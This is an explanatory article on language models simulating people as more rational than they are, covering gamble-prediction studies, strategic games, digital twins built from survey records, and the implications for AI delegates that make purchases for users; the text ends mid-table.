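# Language-model simulations that are more rational than the people they simulate, and AI delegates built on them

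## What does it mean for a simulated person to be too rational?

Researchers sometimes use language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as stand-ins for people. They give a model a survey question or a choice between two gambles and ask it to answer as a human participant would. In many such tests, the simulated participants choose more like the ideal decision-maker of an economics textbook than the real participants do. This tendency is called hyper-rationality. At first it mattered mainly to researchers who hoped to replace human subjects with cheaper simulated ones. It now also matters for assistants that companies build to make choices for their users, because an assistant that wrongly predicts what its user would choose can buy the wrong thing.

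Whether a simulated person is too rational depends on what counts as rational. For example, someone might be offered a choice between $40 for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability, is 0.5 × $100 = $50. Anyone who maximises expected value would therefore gamble, but plenty of sensible people would take the $40.

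Expected utility allows for them. It is the same sum, but with each payoff replaced by its utility, the value the person puts on it. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) credit Bernoulli with proposing that each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before, so that going from $100 to $200 adds more than going from $1,100 to $1,200. Suppose someone's utility grows with the square root of the payoff. Then the $40 is worth about 6.3 units to her and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so she maximises expected utility by taking the $40. If her utility grows in proportion to the payoff, she maximises it by gambling. Either taste is compatible with maximising expected utility, which requires only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry treats this kind of theory as a minimal account of rationality,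 one that sets aside which desires a person ought to have.

"Too rational" means little without a rational benchmark, meaning the choice or answer that is correct by a stated standard, such as expected value, expected utility or plain arithmetic. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses expected value and finds that the models tested often forecast more rational choices than people make. The cautious woman who takes the $40 falls short of that standard, although she has broken no rule of expected utility. A model that predicts she will gamble is therefore hyper-rational if the benchmark is expected value, but if it is expected utility, the prediction is just wrong about how much she dislikes risk.

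A bias is a systematic departure from a specified benchmark of rationality. It may or may not be a mistake, partly because philosophers still argue about the benchmarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (rationality in pursuing whatever ends one has), but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

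### A pattern that no utility function fits

Expected utility is a lenient standard, but some combinations of choices break it whatever the person's taste for risk. The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, who put gambles to separate groups of participants. In one group 78% preferred $30 for sure to an 80% chance of $45. In another, 58% preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Write u for utility and give winning nothing a utility of zero. The two majority preferences then require:

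- $30 for sure over an 80% chance of $45: u(30) > 0.8 × u(45).
- A 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30: 0.2 × u(45) > 0.25 × u(30), which, multiplied by four, is 0.8 × u(45) > u(30).

The second line contradicts the first, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Having both is called the common ratio effect, a form of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The name refers to the fact that both chances of winning shrink by the same factor, here four, between the first pair of gambles and the second. A person who maximises expected value chooses the $45 both times ($36 against $30, then $9 against $7.50). A person who maximises expected utility may choose either amount, but must choose the same one both times.

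Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people give extra weight to certainty. Cutting a sure win to a 25% chance affects them more than cutting an 80% chance to 20%, though both cuts divide the chance by four. They also tried a two-stage version. The game had a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Anyone who got through would face the original choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, but had to choose before the game began. The overall chances of winning are again 25% and 20%, as in the second problem, yet 74% chose the $30. The new wording reversed the majority's preference. This violates the principle that preferences should not depend on how the options are described, which is more basic than expected utility.

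*The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* distinguishes an effect, which is a regularity in a group's choices, from a choice pattern, which belongs to one person. The 1981 experiment shows an effect, but it gives only indirect evidence that individual people contradict themselves, because no participant answered both problems. If the groups were alike, at least 36% of people would have switched from the $30 to the $45, because 78% took the $30 in the first problem and only 42% did in the second. The groups were small (77 and 81 people), and only one participant in ten played for money.

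Some of the gap could also be noise. People often choose differently when asked the same question twice. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four, so the same amount of random error flips more choices in the second problem and moves the shares closer to an even split. McGranaghan and colleagues made this objection in 2024. They asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that, under the common models of noisy choice, error can shrink a majority toward half but cannot turn it into a minority. They therefore count the effect only when the majority prefers a different option in the second problem, as it did in 1981.

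On this stricter test, McGranaghan and colleagues find the common ratio effect in 41% of 143 experimental designs and the reverse effect in 7%. In their own experiments, both figures are 10%. Part of the difference arises because older studies mostly used pairs of gambles with similar expected values, where a switch is easiest to provoke. The 143 designs come from a reanalysis by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, which had already found that the effect depends on how experimenters set up the task.

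The effect therefore looks real, but it is not a fixed trait of every faithful simulation. A model that answers consistently in both problems is hyper-rational only if the people it simulates answer the same problems inconsistently.

### Three questions for a model

Someone who asks a language model about the $40 choice may want to know what the model itself would choose, what people in general would choose, or what a particular person would choose, such as a 52-year-old nurse who has never bought a lottery ticket. "The gamble" may be a reasonable answer about the model's own choice. It is a poor forecast for people in general if most of them take the $40, and it is probably wrong for the nurse.

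These questions are easy to confuse in practice. Liu and colleagues asked models to predict a single participant's choice, to predict the share of participants who would pick each option, and to simulate a participant by saying what "you" would choose. The last wording is very close to asking for the model's own choice. None of the three tasks gives the model a real individual's earlier answers, so the results apply to people in general, not to a particular person like the nurse.

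Simulating a particular person requires a digital twin, a language model given detailed data about one individual and set up to answer as that individual would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built most of their twins by placing a person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, in the model's prompt. Participants spent almost two and a half hours on the questions on average, over four sessions. The questions cover demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and include 16 experiments on heuristics and biases, so the prompt records some of the person's own departures from textbook rationality. The twins all use the same underlying model and differ only in their prompts.

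That shared model has tendencies of its own. After learning to predict text, it went through post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. A researcher may also use chain-of-thought, where the model writes out reasoning steps before it answers. For the opening choice, those steps could easily include multiplying $100 by 0.5, a calculation that a nurse at her kitchen table may never do. In the gamble experiments, the models' forecasts followed expected value much more closely with chain-of-thought than without it.

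### Other ways to get a person wrong

A simulation can be inaccurate without being hyper-rational. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 take the $40 and 40 gamble. If 60 of their twins also take the $40, but many of those 60 are twins of people who gambled, the simulation is inaccurate about individuals but isn't biased toward any benchmark. If all 100 twins take the $40, the simulation is too uniform, and the twins as a group are further from maximizing expected value than the people are. The simulation is hyper-rational by the standard of expected value only if the twins gamble more often than the people do, for instance if 90 of them gamble.

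A twin can be more generous than the person it simulates without being more rational. Suppose a person with $100 to divide would give a stranger $20, and her twin gives $40. Both splits are consistent with expected utility theory, since a person may value what the stranger gets. Peng and colleagues list hyper-rationality as one of five distortions, separate from insufficient variation between twins and from ideological leanings, which include a more trusting, pro-social outlook than the human participants have.

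A simulated population can be both too rational and too uniform. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report textbook answers and compressed variance as separate findings, but one of their tasks produced both. In probability matching, a person predicts a repeated random event, such as a light that is red 70% of the time. Always guessing red gives the most hits, yet many people guess red only about 70% of the time. Every model Zhang and Ma tested chose the option with the most hits, compared with 30% of the human participants. To tell which fault is responsible for a result like this, researchers need tasks where the textbook answer differs from the most common human answer.

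### From a twin to a delegate

An AI delegate is an AI system that makes choices for a person, whereas a twin only has to answer questions. A delegate can either mirror what the person would choose or judge what would be best for them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested mirroring delegates with real money. Their 267 participants each made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent. One agent then received the person's past choices, another received the instructions, and both chose for that person in 13 new lottery problems, which could determine the participant's bonus. The participants also made the new choices themselves, so Ellis and Huang could calculate a match rate, the share of a person's actual choices that the delegate predicts correctly.

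A match rate alone does not show whether a delegate is hyper-rational. Suppose two delegates each match 10 of a user's 13 choices. One errs sometimes toward the higher expected value and sometimes toward the lower, while the other errs only toward the higher. Only the second consistently changes the kind of risks its user takes.

Instructions do not close the gap either, because they are never complete. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and ends up with an extremely long layover that she never thought to rule out. When the instructions don't cover a choice, the delegate may naturally fall back on the model's general picture of how people choose.

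Some consumer products already act on their users' behalf. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that send emails and make purchases through accounts the user opens to them. It also describes rivals from Meta and the startup Instinct. Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

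In its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that these assistants "get things done your way". Suppose that a delegate relies on a hyper-rational simulation of its user to work out what "your way" is. Where the user would take the $40, the delegate gambles. If a user would take the sure $30 and later the long shot at $45, the delegate takes the $45 gamble both times. Neither she nor the developer asked for a different attitude to risk, and the delegate's only instruction may have been to choose as she would. This is an example of correction by default, in which a delegate chooses closer to a rational benchmark than its user would, although nobody set it to do so.

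"Correction" here refers only to the direction of the change, which may not benefit the user. For the woman whose utility grows with the square root of the payoff, the gamble is worth 5 units of utility and the $40 is worth 6.3. A delegate that gambles for her moves her closer to maximizing expected value but leaves her worse off by her own preferences. The common ratio pattern is less clear, because no utility function fits both of her choices, and she would have to change at least one to be consistent.

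Asking the user first helps somewhat. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices a price drop on a television and starts the refund request only after the user approves. But a user who approves a single proposal has not compared it with the alternatives, and she may never learn that she would have picked another one. Researchers who simulate a participant can find errors by comparing the simulation with her real answer, but a delegate acts in place of its user, so in ordinary use she never gives an answer to compare.

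## Do language models expect people to choose more rationally than they do?

Researchers can test what a language model expects people to choose, meaning only what it forecasts, by asking it to predict choices that real people have already made. Liu and colleagues ran this test on thousands of gambles, and also asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices. Later studies have more often recorded what newer models choose for themselves. That is weaker evidence about what the models expect of people, because a model could choose rationally and still correctly forecast that most people won't, as an economics professor can.

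### Predicting choices between gambles

The human choices came from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems that each offer two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times apiece, and the dataset records what share of the answers went to each gamble. Liu and colleagues dropped the problems that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback, which left 9,831.

They described two gambling machines to the model, listed the payoffs and probabilities of each, and asked which one a person would choose. In one version the model had to answer A or B at once, and in the other it used chain-of-thought. In two other tasks, the model forecast the share of people who pick each machine or answered as a participant. These gave broadly similar results, so the figures here come from the first task unless stated otherwise.

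With chain-of-thought, the forecasts of the stronger models followed expected value closely:

| | Correlation with expected value | Problems where the pick had the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 88% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 90% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 97% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 97% | 0.61 |
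| People | 0.48 | 74% | – |

A correlation of 1 in the first column would mean that the forecast was always the gamble with the higher expected value, and 0 would mean no relationship. The percentages come from the squared errors that Liu and colleagues report. When a forecast and a benchmark are both yes/no answers, the squared error is 0 if they agree and 1 if they disagree, so the average squared error is the share of problems on which they disagree. For GPT-4o, the average is 0.028, or about 3%.

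For the human row, Liu and colleagues seem to have counted only which gamble the majority chose, although the dataset contains the share of participants who chose each one. With evenly balanced yes/no answers, the squared error is the share of disagreements, and the correlation equals 1 minus twice that share. The human squared error is 0.258, and 1 − 2 × 0.258 = 0.484, which matches the reported correlation. If so, most participants preferred the higher expected value in about 74% of problems, while GPT-4o predicted that a person would do so in 97%.

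The way the models' answers were recorded could exaggerate the gap between models and people. In a trial of 1,000 problems, the models gave the same chain-of-thought answer every time, so Liu and colleagues recorded a single A or B for each problem. Such answers can match a benchmark that also picks A or B more closely than the percentages of people choosing each option can. The comparison with expected value is fair, however, if the human figure is also a single A or B for each problem. Another task asked for percentages, which allowed the models to hedge. With chain-of-thought, the forecasts of GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value.

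Using a single answer from the model distorts the comparison with people's choices, which uses the share of people who chose each option. If 60% of people choose machine A, a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.01. An answer of "A" counts as a forecast of 100% and has a squared error of 0.16, even though most people chose A. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo each problem many times without chain-of-thought and averaged the answers, but used a single answer with chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought raised its correlation with people's choices slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised its squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. GPT-4o gave a single answer under both conditions, and its squared error fell from 0.199 to 0.164 with chain-of-thought. The increase for GPT-4-Turbo is therefore probably due to the switch to single answers.

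Without chain-of-thought, the models weren't hyper-rational. The correlation with expected value was 0.41 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.28 for GPT-4o, both below the human figure. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's quick answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the forecasts usually weighted payoffs by their probabilities but in a minority of cases ignored the probabilities, as though a 5% chance of $20 were as good as a 95% chance. Expected utility also fitted better than expected value, which suggests that the quick answers made some allowance for the diminishing value of money. The answers given with chain-of-thought could have made little such allowance.

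Describing the person barely changed GPT-4o's forecasts. When the prompt specified a man or a woman in one of three age groups, the forecasts' correlation with expected value stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. When the prompt was about a monkey instead, that correlation fell to 0.87, and the forecasts correlated more strongly with people's actual choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles).

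A result in the appendix conflicts with the headline correlation of 0.94 between GPT-4o's chain-of-thought forecasts and expected value. In a test that varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, the correlation is about 0.54. Two of the entries are identical to entries in the neighbouring table of correlations with human choices, so this may be a copying error, but Liu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

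### Is expected value a fair standard here?

Expected value counts ordinary risk aversion as irrational, so the majority may not have made a mistake in some of the 26% of problems where they chose the option with the lower expected value. The prompt also pushed the models toward expected value by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally will predict the option with the higher expected value, even if it would otherwise expect people to choose differently.

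The payment rule can also make the option with the lower expected value the better choice for participants. According to the prompt, they received 10% of the outcome as a bonus, and nothing if the outcome was negative. Suppose the choice is between a sure $5 and an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. The sure amount has the higher expected value, $5 against $2.50, but it pays a bonus of only 50 cents. The gamble pays a bonus of $2 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $1 on average. Someone who wants the highest average bonus would do better to gamble, but the benchmark would count that choice as irrational.

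However, the stakes were small. Caution makes most sense when a loss would hurt, and 50 cents matters little to most people. In problems without losses, expected value is therefore a more reasonable standard for these participants than for someone investing her savings.

These points affect whether people's choices were irrational, but not whether the forecasts were wrong. Models that reasoned first predicted far fewer departures from expected value than people made. Such forecasts can still be useful, because people take the gamble with the higher expected value more often than not. GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices for this reason.

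### Working out what people like from what they choose

In the second half of the study, Liu and colleagues replaced the gambles with a task adapted from an experiment by the psychologists Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017). In the original experiment, participants saw 47 choices that another person had made, for example between bags of candy. They ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular candy, such as the black one.

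A rational way to do this starts with a rule for how people choose. Let U be the total utility of the candies in a bag. The probability that someone picks bag j is then

P(bag j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_n)].

Under this rule people usually pick the bag they like more, but sometimes they don't. Bayes' rule turns it around, from the choice to the utilities u behind it:

P(u given the choice) = P(the choice given u) × P(u) / P(the choice).

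Suppose that every other candy is worth 1 unit to the person, and that the black one is worth either 1 or 3, with both equally likely at the start. The probability that it is worth 3 then depends on what she turned down to get it:

- If the black candy was the only option, she would have taken it either way. The probability stays at 50%.
- If she turned down one other candy, she would do so 88% of the time if the black one is worth 3 and 50% of the time if it is worth 1. The probability rises to 64%.
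- If she turned down a bag of two, the figures are 73% and 27%, and the probability rises to 73%.
- If she turned down a bag of four, they are 27% and 5%, and the probability rises to 85%.

Jern and colleagues found that rankings based on this kind of reasoning correlated at 0.98 with people's own. GPT-4-Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had every model compare them in pairs, which takes 1,081 comparisons. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with the rational ranking and 0.97 with the human one. Without chain-of-thought, these correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.65.

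In a harder version, the items were electric shocks, so choosing one shock over a bag of two is little evidence of liking it. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with the rational rankings. When people departed from the theory, the model tended to do the same.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models share people's assumption that others choose rationally. This is a much weaker rationality than in the gambles. The rule requires only that people tend to choose what they like, and it allows for errors, so someone who always turns down risky gambles can satisfy it. The figure of 0.97 therefore doesn't show that models, or people, expect others to maximise expected value. The shared assumption may explain why a hyper-rational simulation can look convincing to a human judge. It also matters for a delegate that learns from its user's record, because the delegate may mistake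 a slip for a preference.

For the gambles, Liu and colleagues did not collect human forecasts to compare with the models' forecasts. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people predict others' risky choices to be closer to risk neutrality (indifference to risk for a given expected value) than their own choices are. So people's forecasts err in the same direction as the models', but the relative size of the two errors is unknown.

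### Newer models and their own gambles

Liu and colleagues presented this work at a 2025 machine-learning conference but tested models from 2024, which companies have since replaced several times. Their figures apply to that older generation. More recent evidence on gambles is mostly about the models' own choices.

The clearest comparison with people is in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The choices of three models built for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. The human figure is so low partly because the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to classic problems on which people depart from expected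 value, so it isn't comparable with the 0.48 in choices13k. None of the leading models chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with people's.

The result also depended on how the models learned the odds. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, the leading models' choices moved away from expected value, dramatically for conversational models and less so for reasoning models, while people's choices moved toward it. Models that overestimate people's rationality when the odds are stated might therefore do so less when people choose from experience.

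*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often some recent models chose a gamble over a sure option. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of trials when it had the higher expected value and in 3% when it had the lower one. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 97% and 6% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 84% and 11%. When the two options had equal expected value, all three models were mildly cautious, taking the gamble in only 26% to 32% of trials. Many people give up expected value for the sake of safety, but GPT-5.2 almost never did.

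Models can score well on decision tasks without following textbook reasoning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five models on the Cambridge Gambling Task, where players guess the likelier of two outcomes and then decide how much to bet. It reports that most of the models matched or outscored people, even though all five distorted probabilities more than people did and adjusted their bets less as the odds changed. The high scores came from consistently picking the likelier outcome.

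### Games that reward predicting other people

To choose well in a guessing game, a model has to predict what other people will do, which it doesn't need to do with a gamble because the payoff doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. Economists call this game a beauty contest, after a newspaper competition Keynes described in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers would pick.

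Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should say 33. Someone who expects everyone to reason that far should say 22, and each further step of reasoning lowers the number. Researchers number these steps. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 players. If everyone is fully rational and knows that everyone else is, they all say 0. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Real players rarely say 0, and anyone who does usually loses against ordinary people.

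In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of this game that other researchers had run with people. Each model gave 50 answers per version. The table shows their average guesses in four versions with 18 players. The best guess is the target fraction of the human average, ignoring the small effect of the player's own number.

| | Students, one-half | Students, two-thirds | First-year economics students, two-thirds | Game theory conference, two-thirds |
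|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best guess | 13.5 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

The models guessed below the human average, and so closer to the equilibrium, in 18 of the 20 cases. Alekseenko and colleagues infer that the models expect more sophisticated competitors than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* makes the stronger claim that the models often lose because they overestimate how logical people are.

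The guesses support this only in part. A player who predicted the humans perfectly would also guess below their average, because the target is a fraction of it. The models guessed lower than this best guess in 11 cases and higher in 9. Llama 4 Maverick was always too low, which fits the claim. But against first-year economics students, the other four models guessed too high, as if they expected the students to choose less rationally than they did. Alekseenko and colleagues did not ask the models what average they expected, so the models' beliefs can only be inferred from their guesses.

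The prompt also makes the guesses harder to interpret, because it told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. If the model was imitating a typical student as a result, its guess should be compared with the human average, and nearly all the guesses were too sophisticated by that standard. If it was trying to win, its guess should be compared with the one that would have done best, and the models erred in both directions. The study gives good evidence that these models play more strategically than the people they stand in for, but much weaker evidence that they overestimate how strategically people play.

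The models also did not play perfectly. With only two players and a target of two-thirds, the lower number always wins, so a guess of 0 can never lose. None of the models' explanations mentioned this, and their average guesses against first-year students ranged from 19 to 26.

Estimates of how deeply models reason vary widely. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the explanations that came with the guesses. More than half showed two or more steps of reasoning but stopped short of the equilibrium, and about a fifth reached it. By contrast, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* places its simulated players between level 0 and level 1, below people in earlier experiments. Model size may explain some of this disagreement. In the first version in the table, an older Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) guessed 49 on average, while one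 with 405 billion guessed 21. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, likewise finds that size determines the level of reasoning across six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

In games about cooperation, models can end up further from the equilibrium than people. Teo also had the Qwen models play a game in which four players decide over ten rounds how much of 20 tokens to put into a common pot. Each token returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and a purely selfish player gives nothing. People start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the rounds go on. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, and didn't drop even in the final round, which the prompt had announced. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) compares 15 studies of strategic games and similarly finds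 that models are often fairer or more cooperative than people, but closer to the equilibrium in guessing games. In one of these studies, which used a prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish choice is to defect, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

Some language models can learn an opponent's departures from ideal play when they see enough of them, at least when the opponent is a simple program. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared 411 people with four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 computer programs with exploitable habits. The equilibrium strategy, choosing each move at random a third of the time, only breaks even on average, so a player has to depart from it to exploit those habits. The strongest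 models won more often than people and beat more complex opponents. Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's next move. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent's habits in more detail than the best one for people.

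## Do digital twins of particular people share those people's biases?

The models discussed so far were given almost no information about the people whose choices they predicted. An obvious remedy is to give the model a detailed record of one person, including mistakes she has made. A model that has her wrong answer to one misleading question could predict that she will fall for another.

*Database Report: Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, *Marketing Science*, 2025) describes a dataset for building such twins. The dataset contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to the 500 or so questions that Peng and colleagues put in their twins' prompts. Of these questions, 279 measure personality, 85 test cognitive abilities and 48 come from the experiments on heuristics and biases. The last of the four sessions repeated some earlier questions, so researchers can see how consistently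 people answer.

The first twins made from these data were 72% accurate, on average, at predicting answers that the model had not seen. People's own earlier answers predict their later ones with an accuracy of about 82%, so the twins came fairly close to the best accuracy one could expect. But they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the human sample. An experimental effect is often a small difference between two groups, which a model can miss even when its predictions are close to most people's answers.

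Peng and colleagues list two further weaknesses of this first test. It did not compare the twins with simpler simulations, such as those based only on a person's demographics. It also used well-known experiments, so the model may have reproduced published results that were in its training text, a problem called leakage.

### New questions for the same people

To get around both problems, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The topics ranged from hiring algorithms to luxury sweaters, and some of the material had never been published. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's full record in its prompt. It answered the same questions as that person, in the same randomly assigned version. Before collecting the data, the team preregistered the 164 outcomes it would measure.

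The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare in size to the correlation between height and intelligence. They calculated it across people for each outcome, so it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. An earlier project, which built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A high correlation is easier to get that way, because a twin can match preferences that most people share without capturing anything particular to its person. For example, if nearly everyone likes holidays more than dental work, a twin that ranks them in the same order will score better.

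The study's other main measure, accuracy, is 1 minus the average gap between person and twin as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six, so its accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal data and 0.629 for random answers. Twins that had only the 14 demographic answers scored 0.746, and the difference from the full twins could easily be chance. The other questions, which had taken people more than two hours, added almost nothing to accuracy. They did help the twins tell people apart, since the correlation fell to 0.145 when twins had only the demographic answers.

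Some of the weakness comes from the task rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records, together with up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. The model needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions. The twins' correlation of 0.20 is low, but the records may not allow a much higher one.

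Peng and colleagues repeated the studies with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, two other models and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on Twin-2K-500. None did significantly better. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

### Where the twins did too well

A low correlation shows that twins are poor copies of individuals, but not that they err toward a rational benchmark. For that, the relevant results come from questions that have a right answer, or at least one that experts recommend. The prompt told the model to answer as the person would while "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The twins still gave the right or recommended answer far more often than the people did:

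| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct definition of a fee | 51.8% | 99.9% |
| Chose to make a rough estimate from partial information | 59.4% | 99.9% |
| Drew conclusions from a company's data instead of just summarizing them | 71.5% | 99.8% |
| Knew that TikTok bases recommendations on past behavior | 90.2% | 99.6% |
| Rated TikTok videos to influence later recommendations | 53.0% | 78.2% |
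| Rated Netflix titles to influence later recommendations | 54.3% | 99.5% |

The first row comes from a study of 400 people and 19 kinds of fee, such as the resort fees that hotels charge. Each person saw six of the fees and chose among four definitions of each. The questions tested factual knowledge, so this is hyper-rationality only in the broad sense that the twins failed to reproduce people's ignorance. The survey's design may also have widened the gap. It showed participants the correct definition after each answer, and each twin received its survey as a block of text. Any definitions left in that text would have revealed the answers, although GPT-4.1 would probably have got most of them right without them.

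The next two rows come from a study of 1,323 participants that tested what its designers call quantitative intuition, the ability to combine numbers with judgment. One question gave participants a few pieces of information and asked whether they would make a rough estimate. Only one twin declined to estimate. The designers regard estimating as the better response, but preferring to wait for more data is not an arithmetic error, so this benchmark is weaker than the one for fees.

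The same study also asked people to describe how they think, and the twins matched these self-descriptions much better. The average score for an analytical mindset was 3.58 for people and 3.57 for twins, with a correlation of about 0.5 between person and twin. A twin could therefore describe its person's thinking style fairly well but still respond to a problem like nearly every other twin. For a delegate, the response to the problem matters more than the self-description, because a delegate's job is to make choices.

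The last two rows have no obvious benchmark. Rating videos to influence an algorithm makes sense for someone who cares what it recommends, and many people may not. Other answers in this study don't suggest cool calculation. On TikTok, 18% of the twins said they had clicked "like" on content they didn't particularly like because of social pressure, compared with 4% of the people.

#### Two effects from shopping

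The study also tested two biases in how people choose between products. Suppose a shop sells one printer for $100 with a quality score of 60 and another for $150 with a score of 80. It then adds a third for $160 with a score of 75. Nobody has a reason to buy the third, because the second is cheaper and better. Yet adding it tends to draw buyers from the first printer to the second, which now looks good by comparison. This shift, called the attraction effect, departs from a basic rational benchmark because the first two printers haven't changed.

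To produce the compromise effect, the shop would instead add a $200 printer with a score of 100. People then tend to choose the $150 printer more often because it is now the middle option.

Peng and colleagues tested both effects on 501 people and their digital twins, using newly written descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans. The people showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed the compromise effect, and the twins were less likely to choose an option when it was the middle one.

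The paper counts both missing effects as signs of hyper-rationality, but only the missing attraction effect supports that reading. People overall did not show the compromise effect either, so the twins matched them on it. The best argument for counting it anyway is that people who spent longer on their decisions did show the effect, while their twins did not. The missing attraction effect may also have another explanation. The twins chose the option that the third product was supposed to favor far more often than people did overall, which left less room for the third product to make it more popular.

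#### How much weight the pattern can bear

Peng and colleagues preregistered the outcomes, the use of correlation and many of the comparisons within individual studies, but not hyper-rationality. They identified it and the other four distortions afterward, by looking through the results for ways the twins differed from people. They labeled only 10 of the 164 outcomes as tests of rationality.

An exploratory search like this tends to collect the results that fit a pattern. The gaps for fees and rough estimates are far too large to be chance, but it is less certain that they reflect a general tendency, particularly since the twins were much more biased than people in one classic experiment on organ donation, where the twins tended to keep the default option.

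### Sixteen classic biases

Zhang and Ma's study is a more direct test of bias, because it took the 16 effects in Twin-2K-500 and counted how many the twins reproduced. Instead of relying on the original publications, Zhang and Ma compared the twins with the people in the dataset. The results depended heavily on the underlying model:

| Model | Effects reproduced, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 5 |
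| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 |
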